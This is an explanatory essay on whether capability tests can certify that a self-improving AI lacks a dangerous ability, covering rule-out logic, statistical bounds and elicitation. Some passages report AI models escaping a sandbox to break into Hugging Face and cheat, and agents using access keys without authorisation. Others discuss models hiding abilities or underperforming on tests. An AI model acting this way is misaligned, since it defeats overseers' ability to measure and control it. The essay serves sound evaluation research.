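# Can Capability Tests Certify That a Self-Improving AI System Lacks a Dangerous Ability?

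## What a capability test measures and what certifying absence would mean

In a dangerous-capability test, people try under controlled conditions to get an AI system to do something harmful, or something that a harmful project would require. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests on their models, as do government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Testers look for the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and do AI research without people. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

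When a model fails a capability test, the developer often concludes that it lacks the ability. How far the failure supports that conclusion depends on what the test measured and whether the system changes afterward. Some systems change by gathering new tools, rewriting their own code, or doing part of the research that produces the next model.

### How developers run a test

Before releasing the large language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it could take over the job of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the evidence step by step.

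The work starts with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm. Here the main worry is that models doing a large share of AI research on their own could speed up progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and containing risk stop working.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must take stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's rulebook at the time, set one threshold at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to meet a stricter security standard and write a case explaining the risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and how the company had contained them.

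Nobody can employ the model for a year and see how it does, so testers use proxy tasks, smaller jobs that stand in for the real one. Anthropic had several sets:

- 45 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour
- a first research suite, in which the model had to improve machine-learning code, for example by speeding up the training of a small language model
- a second research suite, built partly from scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's own researchers had worked on

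Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything the model can do on such tasks. Anthropic's testers gave the model tools and external memory, read through its failures, and rewrote the prompts to fix them. They ran each evaluation 30 times and in most cases reported the best score.

The second research suite was scored as a weighted average over tasks, and a score under 0.6 would have counted as ruling out the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. It solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 software problems, just under the mark of 22.5, but by then Anthropic had put in place the precautions tied to that easier checkpoint and moved on to the harder tests.

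Finally, one team writes a report, another criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but they could not rely on the automated tests, because the model had passed most of them. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, noted that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The question was whether three months of better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then went back to the five who had leaned towards yes. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the published count became zero out of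 16. Anthropic reports no such follow-up with the other eleven, so the second round could only lower the count. The company called this rule-out more tenuous than any before it and prepared the risk case anyway.

Other developers work similarly. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the common sequence in company safety plans: work out how the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take action if it succeeds.

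### Ability and tendency

A capability is what a system can do under some stated way of using it, which is separate from what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that a model may obediently help a criminal, which makes it dangerous even though it isn't misbehaving. A model that constantly breaks rules, on the other hand, may be too weak for it to matter. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. This required both the skill to break in and a tendency to act beyond what they had been told to do.

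Testers have to separate capability from tendency because a refusal and an inability can produce the same score. They usually do this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running harmful influence campaigns, the ordinary version refused, which is evidence about tendency. The helpful-only version tried but stayed well below what an autonomous operation would need, and that result is evidence about capability. Only the helpful-only result would still be informative if someone stole the model and trained the refusals away.

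An argument that a system is safe can use evidence about both its abilities and its propensities. For sabotage, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists assessments showing that models lack the ability to carry it out irreversibly and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive. A claim of absence here concerns only ability.

### The logic of a rule-out

Anthropic's second research suite is a rule-out test. The reasoning behind it is that anyone fit to be an entry-level researcher could do the bulk of these tasks, so a model that can't do them isn't a replacement for one. Write D for the dangerous ability and T for the ability to pass the test:

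1. If a system has D, it has T.
2. This system lacks T.
3. So it lacks D.

The argument is valid, but it only applies when a system lacks T. A system that has T may or may not have D. The score of 0.6124 therefore removed one argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, but it did not show that the model could.

Real tests are noisy, so a probabilistic version is closer to practice. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of systems with the dangerous ability would pass the suite, as would 50 percent of systems without it. A failure then multiplies the odds that a system has the ability by 0.05/0.50, or one tenth. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. If nearly every system without the ability also passes, a pass barely changes the odds.

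Either premise can be false. Barnett and Thiergart question the first, that a system must be able to succeed at the proxy to succeed at the dangerous task. A system could fail the proxy and still be dangerous if it can cause the harm in a way the testers did not think of. Barnett and Thiergart think the premise may be defensible for misuse by people, provided the testers understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend it for systems acting on their own, which might cause the harm by methods humans would not use. In the research example, a system might be very bad at running a small, tidy project and still speed up the field by trying a hundred thousand crude variations.

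The second premise holds only if the system cannot pass the test, but the testers have seen only that it did not pass. *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives the example of GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers built the right software around it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brought out and the ability the best effort could bring out.

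Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, applies two questions from her training as a biochemist: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? If a model finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols, the test shows that it can do that task. Claiming that it can also help someone work out why their own experiment failed requires separate evidence.

### A complete claim of absence

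The claim "the system lacks ability X" leaves at least six things unspecified, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

The first is the version. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and found that some were stronger in biology and others in cyber or autonomy tasks. Even fixing the weights (the numbers that training produces) doesn't fully specify what a user gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights and different safeguards, so a statement about what a user can get from one may be false for the other.

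Tools matter at least as much. One task in the Opus 4.6 tests was to make a piece of low-level code run faster. The best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. On Anthropic's scale, a 200-fold speedup corresponds to about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup to about 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same weights from just below the 8-hour level to above the 40-hour level.

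What a model enables also depends on who uses it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether they finished the physical work. An expert team, by contrast, used specialised models in 2026 to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, built nearly 300 of them, and got 16 that worked.

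Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.02, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts is about 45 percent.

A claim also needs a time span, because people keep finding better ways to use a model even when its weights don't change. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated six months of such improvements as sufficient reason for a new full assessment.

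Certifying that a system lacks a dangerous ability also requires someone to decide how often it may succeed at the dangerous task, and that limit depends on the harm. For automated research, even a low success rate could matter, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies and keep only the work that survives review.

X can also change. The threshold for Opus 4.6 was the work of one entry-level researcher. Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and the trend points to further acceleration. A finding of "below the threshold" in February therefore doesn't mean the same thing as one in September.

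With everything filled in, a claim of absence for an imaginary Model M might read:

> The final snapshot of Model M, with its refusal training removed, works in scaffold S (a terminal, a code editor, web search and a memory file). An experienced research engineer gives it week-long assignments of the kind an entry-level researcher would get, and leaves it alone. The model makes ten attempts at each assignment, and a senior researcher judges the best one. It succeeds on fewer than 1 in 100 assignments. This holds for three months from the date of the test, even if S is improved in that time.

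One trial here is one assignment with its ten attempts, and the success rate p is the probability that such a trial succeeds. The claim is that p is below 0.01. It is still vague in places ("of the kind"), but a test could provide evidence against it. Anthropic's survey question had some of the same parts, including the job and the three months. The probability of over 50 percent in that question was how confident the respondent had to be that the replacement was possible, not how often the model succeeds.

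### Three forms of self-improvement

Self-improvement can mean at least three things, and they damage different parts of the claim about Model M.

A system can improve while its weights stay fixed by writing itself small programs to use as tools, keeping notes on what worked, and gaining permissions. The snapshot stays the same, but scaffold S changes. The claim covers three months of improvements to S, but the testers had to guess what those would be, and now the system is making them too. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a ratchet in which such gains almost never go away, while the number of possible tool combinations grows exponentially with the number of tools, so testers can't try them all.

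**A system that rewrites its own code or weights** changes the subject of the claim, because a test of the original program is not a test of its replacement, however small the edit. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a program made up of a model checkpoint plus code. An update is a proposal to replace that program with another, which an automatic procedure, the gate, accepts or rejects. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) has a similar set-up, in which the system proposes a change to its own parameters at every step. The line between this case and adding tools is blurry, since Moser and colleagues also count a rewritten prompt or a new policy for using tools as an update.

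When a laboratory's models do much of the work on the next model, no single system edits itself. Model M does not change and the claim about it may remain true, but its successor arrives sooner than it otherwise would have, so three months becomes a long time between tests. Developers can sometimes apply one model's test result to another. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the automated-research threshold because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That reasoning requires the model being judged to be weaker than the one it is compared with, and a successor is usually stronger.

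Such a laboratory may also use its models to build the tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model and to analyse the results. The company did not think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it. In September 2026 Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers and engineers.

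### Five views of what tests can establish

People who have thought about this disagree about how much of a claim like the one for Model M a finite set of tests can support. Their positions fall roughly into five views:

- A finite test can support a bounded claim of absence, in the form of an upper limit on the success rate under a stated procedure.
- Tests show only what a system can at least do, and failures don't reveal the most it could do.
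- No fixed test can certify a system that changes itself, because any procedure that always ends in a verdict will misjudge some possible change.
- The thing to certify is each proposed change, with a gate that accepts or rejects it before it takes effect.
- Absence is a dated judgment that people reach from several kinds of evidence and have to renew.

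## The view that a finite test can support a bounded claim of absence

When surgeons report a long series of operations without a death, the series puts an upper limit on the plausible risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that this limit is about 3/n for n patients. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3 percent, and a thousand with up to 0.3 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes regulators asking for the same calculation when a suspected side effect had not appeared in trials.

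According to the bounded view, if an AI model fails every trial of a capability test, its success rate may still be above zero, but a high rate becomes hard to believe. If the trials are independent and resemble the situation the claim is about, evaluators can calculate how high a rate the test excludes.

### The zero-event bound

Let p again be the success rate per trial. A system fails one trial with probability 1 − p, and fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the highest p at which such a run of failures would still happen 5 percent of the time:

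(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives the surgeons' 3/n.

If none of 520 trials succeeds, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57 percent, about 1 in 174. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts, is this size. Smaller tests give much weaker bounds. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports zero false admissions among 20 components in a check of an AI evaluation procedure, and concludes only that the rate is under 13.9 percent.

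Testers can also start from the bound they want and work out how many trials it requires. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials for a bound of 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The claim about Model M, with its limit of 1 in 100, would therefore need 299 assignments. Each assignment is a week's work and allows ten attempts, for a total of 2,990 attempts. A suite of 45 problems, like the software set that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6, could not get the bound below 6.4 percent even if a model failed all of them.

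The 95 percent describes the test procedure. If the true rate is above the bound, the system will fail every trial less than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

Testers can still support the 1 percent bound if one trial succeeds, but they need 473 trials instead of 299.

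### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out what harmful behaviour it will produce. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the rate of harmful outputs: an elevated rate p, and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n clean trials, the odds that the rate is elevated get multiplied by the likelihood ratio

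Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

Suppose the elevated rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is half that. Then 520 clean trials give a Λ of about 0.07, so the odds that the model has the elevated rate fall by a factor of 14. A model with a 1 percent rate should have produced about five harmful outputs, so seeing none would be surprising. If both rates were ten times smaller, the same 520 clean trials would be nearly worthless as evidence, because even the worse model would be expected to produce only half a harmful output. Λ would be 0.77, and a 50 percent probability that the model has the elevated rate should fall only to about 44 percent.

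How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would cost 100 times as much as a needless delay, and the odds start out even, a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates how many trials various claims take, with r at one half:

| What a clean result should do | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
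| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5 percent | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

False certification here means declaring an ability absent when it is present at rate p. The probability of this after n clean trials is (1 − p)^n.

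Kaur's two theorems are about the line between the claims a laboratory can afford to support and the ones it can't. Let N be the largest number of independent trials it can run, and τ the factor by which it wants the odds to shrink, so that halving them means τ = 0.5. The line is at a rate of roughly

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

A feasible number of clean trials is enough for any rate above this threshold but not for rates below it, however varied the prompts. With N at 100,000 and τ and r both at one half, the threshold is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to the medical literature of the 1980s. A laboratory can use it to work out what a test could support before running it.

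The second theorem holds for a fixed scoring rule. A judge who also counts partial successes will record more events, and the higher rate can put a category back above the threshold, but the claim then covers partial successes too.

The choice of r has a limited effect. For many capability claims, the natural alternative is a system that never succeeds, so r is zero and the required test size roughly halves. A test that was too small by a factor of a thousand would still be far too small.

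Kaur finds that, with 520 trials and r at one half, a test with no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than a test with exactly one whenever the elevated rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. At 1 percent, it is 1.4 times as strong. This favors clean tests less than it seems to, because at that rate both outcomes point towards safety. One harmful output is still far fewer than the five expected from the worse model. The two outcomes point in opposite directions, with the clean test as the stronger evidence, only when the elevated rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. Kaur also grants that if the question is whether the system can do the thing at all, under any procedure, one reproduced success is strong evidence and a clean test is almost none. The bounded view is about rates, so people can use it only if they are willing to specify one.

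### Eight test suites against the arithmetic

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent when a model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1 in 100, but none has the roughly 3,000 needed when the rate is 1 in 1,000. At that lower rate, a model would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59 percent of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73 percent of the time.

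A suite can be large enough to bound one model's harm rate but much too small to show that the model is safer than the previous version. If a new version halves a harm rate of 1 percent, the suites have a 15 to 59 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit checks only the size of the suites, using the number of items in each and harm rates that Kaur assumed. One of the eight, XSTest, uses harmless prompts to see whether models refuse too much, so a perfect result on it would mean something quite different. Most of the others record whether a model complies with harmful requests, which mixes ability with tendency. The arithmetic is the same for pure capability tests, but they often have even fewer trials, because a task that takes an expert a day costs far more to write and run than a prompt.

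### Why one expert campaign can outweigh thousands of prompts

More informative trials can make up for the shortage. The likelihood ratio still applies if each trial is a campaign instead of a prompt, with a skilled team spending weeks trying to bring out the ability by any means it likes. If q1 is the probability that the campaign succeeds against a system that has the dangerous ability, and q0 is the probability that it appears to succeed against one that doesn't, then one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

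Kaur's example sets q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.1, so one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine, and three cut them by a factor of more than 700. A tester would need about 4,400 failed single prompts to match one failed campaign if the dangerous model responds to 1 prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one to half as many. These rates are invented to show how the formula behaves, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign. Still, this is probably the best argument for the bounded view on rare and catastrophic abilities, where adding prompts is hopeless.

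The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on the gap between q1 and q0. If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems but also appears to succeed against 85 percent of harmless ones, because the judges accept plausible nonsense, one failure cuts the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5.

Testers can easily inflate the number of trials, perhaps without meaning to. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from scratch, ideally with a different person who knows nothing about the first attempt.

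All of this depends on q1, which testers can only learn by running the campaign on a positive control, a system known to have the ability. If the team can't bring out the ability in that system, its failure to do so in a new one is very weak evidence that the new system lacks it. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a medical trial found no side effects to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as controls, but almost none publish how often their procedure succeeds on them.

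The control needs enough runs to estimate q1 well. If a campaign brings out the ability in ten out of ten runs on the control, the lower limit on q1, calculated as before, is 0.05^(1/10), or 74 percent. If q1 is at that limit and q0 is still 0.1, one failed campaign against a new system cuts the odds that the system has the ability by a factor of about 3.5 instead of nine.

A control can also mislead. If the new system recognises the test and deliberately underperforms while the control does not, the measured q1 is too high. For an ability that no system has yet shown, such as replacing a whole research staff, there may be no control. Human experts can show that a task is doable, but they don't fail in the same ways models do.

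### Stopping early, and testing for many abilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers start by assuming that the system is dangerous, with a success rate at or above some threshold. They run n trials, count k successes, and reject the assumption only if so few successes would be unlikely at the threshold rate. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability is absent. When k is zero, the test reduces to the zero-event bound. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

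They also propose checking the results after every trial, using a sequential test that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The tester picks a dangerous rate and a lower, acceptable rate, and keeps a running score. In *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), each failure adds ln[(1 − acceptable)/(1 − dangerous)] to the score and each success adds ln(acceptable/dangerous), which is negative. Testing stops when the score crosses either an upper limit, which supports a claim of absence, or a lower limit.

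Suppose the dangerous rate is 1 percent, the acceptable rate is 0.1 percent, and the tester tolerates a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. A fixed-length test needs 628 trials and allows up to two successes. In the sequential test, each failure adds 0.009 to a score, each success subtracts 2.3, and the score has to reach 2.94, which takes 326 trials if all of them are failures. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, some tests will run longer, and the average is a little over 400 trials, about a third fewer than in the fixed-length test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 percent when the ability is truly absent.

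But no stopping rule can reduce the 299 clean trials required. A system with a 1 percent success rate produces m clean trials in a row with probability 0.99^m, so any rule that certifies after fewer than 299 will wrongly certify such a system more than 5 percent of the time. Stopping rules save trials only relative to plans that allow a few successes.

An ordinary test's stated error rate also no longer holds if testers check results as they come in and stop when they like them. A team that discards every run containing a success and starts over will eventually get a run with none, for almost any ability. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that keep their error rate however the auditor picks the next case and whenever the auditor stops.

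Developers usually test for several abilities, which raises the chance that at least one result is wrong. If a system has ten dangerous abilities, each at a rate of exactly 1 percent, and each gets its own test of 299 trials, the chance that at least one of them wrongly comes out as absent is about 40 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections, Bonferroni's and a less strict relative due to Simes. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten abilities each test gets 0.5 percent instead of 5, and the number of clean trials needed is

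n = ln 0.005 / ln 0.99 ≈ 528

That's 77 percent more trials per ability. The number grows slowly after that, to 757 per ability for a hundred abilities. The increase can be even smaller in sequential testing. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), a study of how to detect groups that a system harms, found that the correction lengthened sequential tests only modestly.

A developer needs the correction to certify each ability separately, but not to make the single claim that all ten abilities are below 1 percent, provided it makes that claim only if all ten tests are clean. If the claim is false, at least one ability is above 1 percent, and that ability's test had at most a 5 percent chance of coming out clean. So 299 trials per ability are enough for the joint claim. Decisions to release a model often have this all-or-nothing form, so the larger number of trials the correction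 requires will sometimes be more than necessary.

### Related prompts

The bound assumes independent trials, but test suites often consist of many variations on a few templates. A model that fails one version of a question will probably fail a paraphrase too, so the second failure adds little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a family and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 items to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153 and the bound would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. (Kaur warns that this is a rough guide, and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a published bound.)

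Design effects vary widely across real test suites. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice generated from rules, has correlations of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule. Its design effect is around 40, so its roughly 5,000 questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of models on a broad knowledge test, grouping questions by subject, and found a median design effect of only 1.88, though one pair had a design effect of 31.5.

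Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes the same problem. One measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had 670 judged results from only 52 distinct prompts. If a test like that found no instances, the bound would be 0.45 percent when counting results but 5.6 percent when counting prompts.

The objection holds for many published numbers, but it doesn't undermine the method. Testers can count families instead of items, report the correlation, and spend their money on new tasks instead of new wordings. They would still get a bound, though a weaker one.

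### Tests that don't resemble use

A clean result puts an upper bound on the model's success rate in the kind of trial the testers ran. The bound doesn't extend to anything else without some link between those trials and real use. A model could fail on every prompt the testers are likely to write and still succeed on most of the prompts attackers will write.

Kaur compared two suites of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this evidence is weaker than it looks because the suites are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. The right comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

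A better reply is that a test can differ from real use if it is at least as easy for the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* uses this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the claim is that a system isn't capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides the risk into combinations of attacker, method and target, and focuses on the easiest ones. A system that can't manage those very probably can't manage the harder ones, so testers don't have to test everything attackers might do.

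The institute acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable as results near the level that would call for stronger precautions, because it then matters more whether the tasks represent the real danger and whether the threshold is in the right place. A model that fails easy tasks badly is a good candidate for a claim of absence, but the argument is much weaker for a model that fails only the hard ones.

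*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. For full marks, a report must state which scores would indicate that an ability is present and which would indicate that it is absent, justify those ranges, and state whether the developer chose them before running the test.

### Many attempts

Even with a success rate of only 0.57 percent, a system given 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9943^1000, which is over 99 percent. About 120 attempts are enough for an even chance. So 520 clean trials provide little assurance against an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can tell when an attempt has worked.

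If the true rate is exactly at the limit set by n clean trials, then n further attempts will succeed at least once with probability 95 percent. The chance of any success in 1,000 attempts stays below 1 percent only if the rate per attempt is below about 1 in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 clean trials. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that.

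One reply is to put the repetition inside the trial, as the claim about Model M does by counting ten attempts at an assignment as one trial. The bound then applies directly to what the user gets. But each trial takes ten times as many attempts, and the method is unworkable for an attacker who can make a million attempts, because each trial would have to include a million.

Testers can also use the structure of the task. Many dangerous projects consist of steps that have to succeed in order, and testers can start a system at each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2024 test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one, a deployed system could make before its chance of finishing the whole task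 might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the system back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps the milestones it has already passed.

When a system makes B attempts at a task with k milestones, and each attempt has a small chance p of passing the next milestone, its chance of finishing depends on whether failures erase its progress. If they do, it needs k successes in a row, and the chance is about B·p^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B. In practice, a system would keep a lot of its progress. For example, an agent that has rented a server doesn't lose it because the next command fails.

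These numbers also depend on the assumption that the system's success rate at each milestone is no higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this assumption. The assumption would be false if the system learned from its earlier attempts.

Testers can also learn more from each failure. A prompt that fails once still has some probability of succeeding on another try, and testers can measure that probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured it for many prompts, looked at how the highest values grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend. From 900 prompts they forecast the risk for 90,000, and for misuse the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. The method is useful as a warning that trouble may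 appear at scale. It is weaker as a certificate because it assumes that test and use draw on the same kind of prompts, and because some of the forecasts are too low.

According to Kaur, the most important open question is whether smarter search can find a behaviour in fewer trials than random sampling, which takes about 1/p trials when the behaviour occurs at rate p. There has been progress on text generation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a model partway through its answers and use its internal activity to judge which ones are heading towards the rare behaviour. They copy those, drop some of the ordinary ones, and weight the remaining answers so that the estimate is still correct on average. This gave more reliable estimates than plain sampling for the same effort. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating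 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only in very small models and only for a single word or word fragment.

None of this yet covers an agent that works for a week with tools. An estimate that is correct on average can still be zero on most runs and far too high on a few. Parulekar and Liu found that some existing methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest events because the search had not found any input that triggered them.

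## The view that tests show only what a system can at least do

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, build their argument on this asymmetry. Successes set a lower bound on what the model can do, but failures don't set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything. Someone may later get the model to do a task it failed by using more training, a better scaffold, or a way of using the model that nobody has tried.

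Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that a score on a sample of questions predicts the score on similar questions, so they don't dispute the statistics of the bounded view. They object to inferring that a model lacks an ability because it fails under a particular procedure. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous project may also learn the missing skill from the material it is working with. They think that more thorough testing can't remove this limitation as long as testers infer ability from behaviour.

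Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of the argument for systems that conceal what they can do. Mahran describes every agent, including the evaluator, by which inputs it can tell apart. A system that can tell apart everything the evaluator can is able to answer as though it made no finer distinctions, and the evaluator then can't distinguish it from a weaker system. But a system that confuses two inputs must answer both the same way, which the evaluator will notice after trying both. Behaviour can therefore prove that a system draws a distinction, but it can prove that the system doesn't only if the system cooperates. The proof assumes that the system knows how the evaluator perceives things and can compute the right imitation, which is itself a skill. It is less relevant to a cooperative model whose testers haven't found the right way to ask.

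### The assumptions behind a rule-out

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions that developers make when they treat a model's failure on tests as evidence of safety. Some concern the model being tested, and the rest concern its successors, because developers also hope to see precursor abilities as warning signs before the dangerous ability appears.

| About | Assumption | Their verdict in 2024 |
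|---|---|---|
| This model | Testers have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for misuse by people, much harder for systems acting alone |
| This model | A system that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse, unclear how for systems acting alone |
| This model | Testers have brought out the relevant abilities | Perhaps for misuse, unclear how for systems acting alone |
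| Later models | Testers have considered every route open to the next model | Not yet for misuse, not feasible for systems acting alone |
| Later models | The proxy tasks measure the precursors | As hard as for this model |
| Later models | The dangerous ability needs the precursors | Not rigorously |
| Later models | Testers have brought out the precursors | As hard as for this model |
| Later models | The gap is wide enough to catch the precursors first | No |
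| Later models | Developers track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, with honest reporting |
| Later models | Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Needs a track record that nobody had |

Nobody can check from test results alone that the testers covered every route to harm, because a route they missed won't appear in the results. Recent experience supports Barnett and Thiergart where systems act alone. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can train other models, some agents found access keys for online services and used them without authorisation to generate training data. Both routes look obvious in hindsight. For misuse, experts can at least look for the same routes as attackers, though they still have to be as good at finding them.

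A proxy task may suit one kind of user and not another. Troubleshooting a failed experiment is a reasonable proxy when the user is a novice working alone in a laboratory, but a poor one when the user is a trained team, which can do its own troubleshooting and may only want help with design. Tests of precursors have the same problem.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether abilities arrive in a predictable order. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, horizons on its narrower cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. This steady growth supports the developers, because models usually manage short tasks before long ones. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30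 percent of tasks, depending on the suite, so a model may gain a dangerous ability before it can do the single task chosen as a warning sign.

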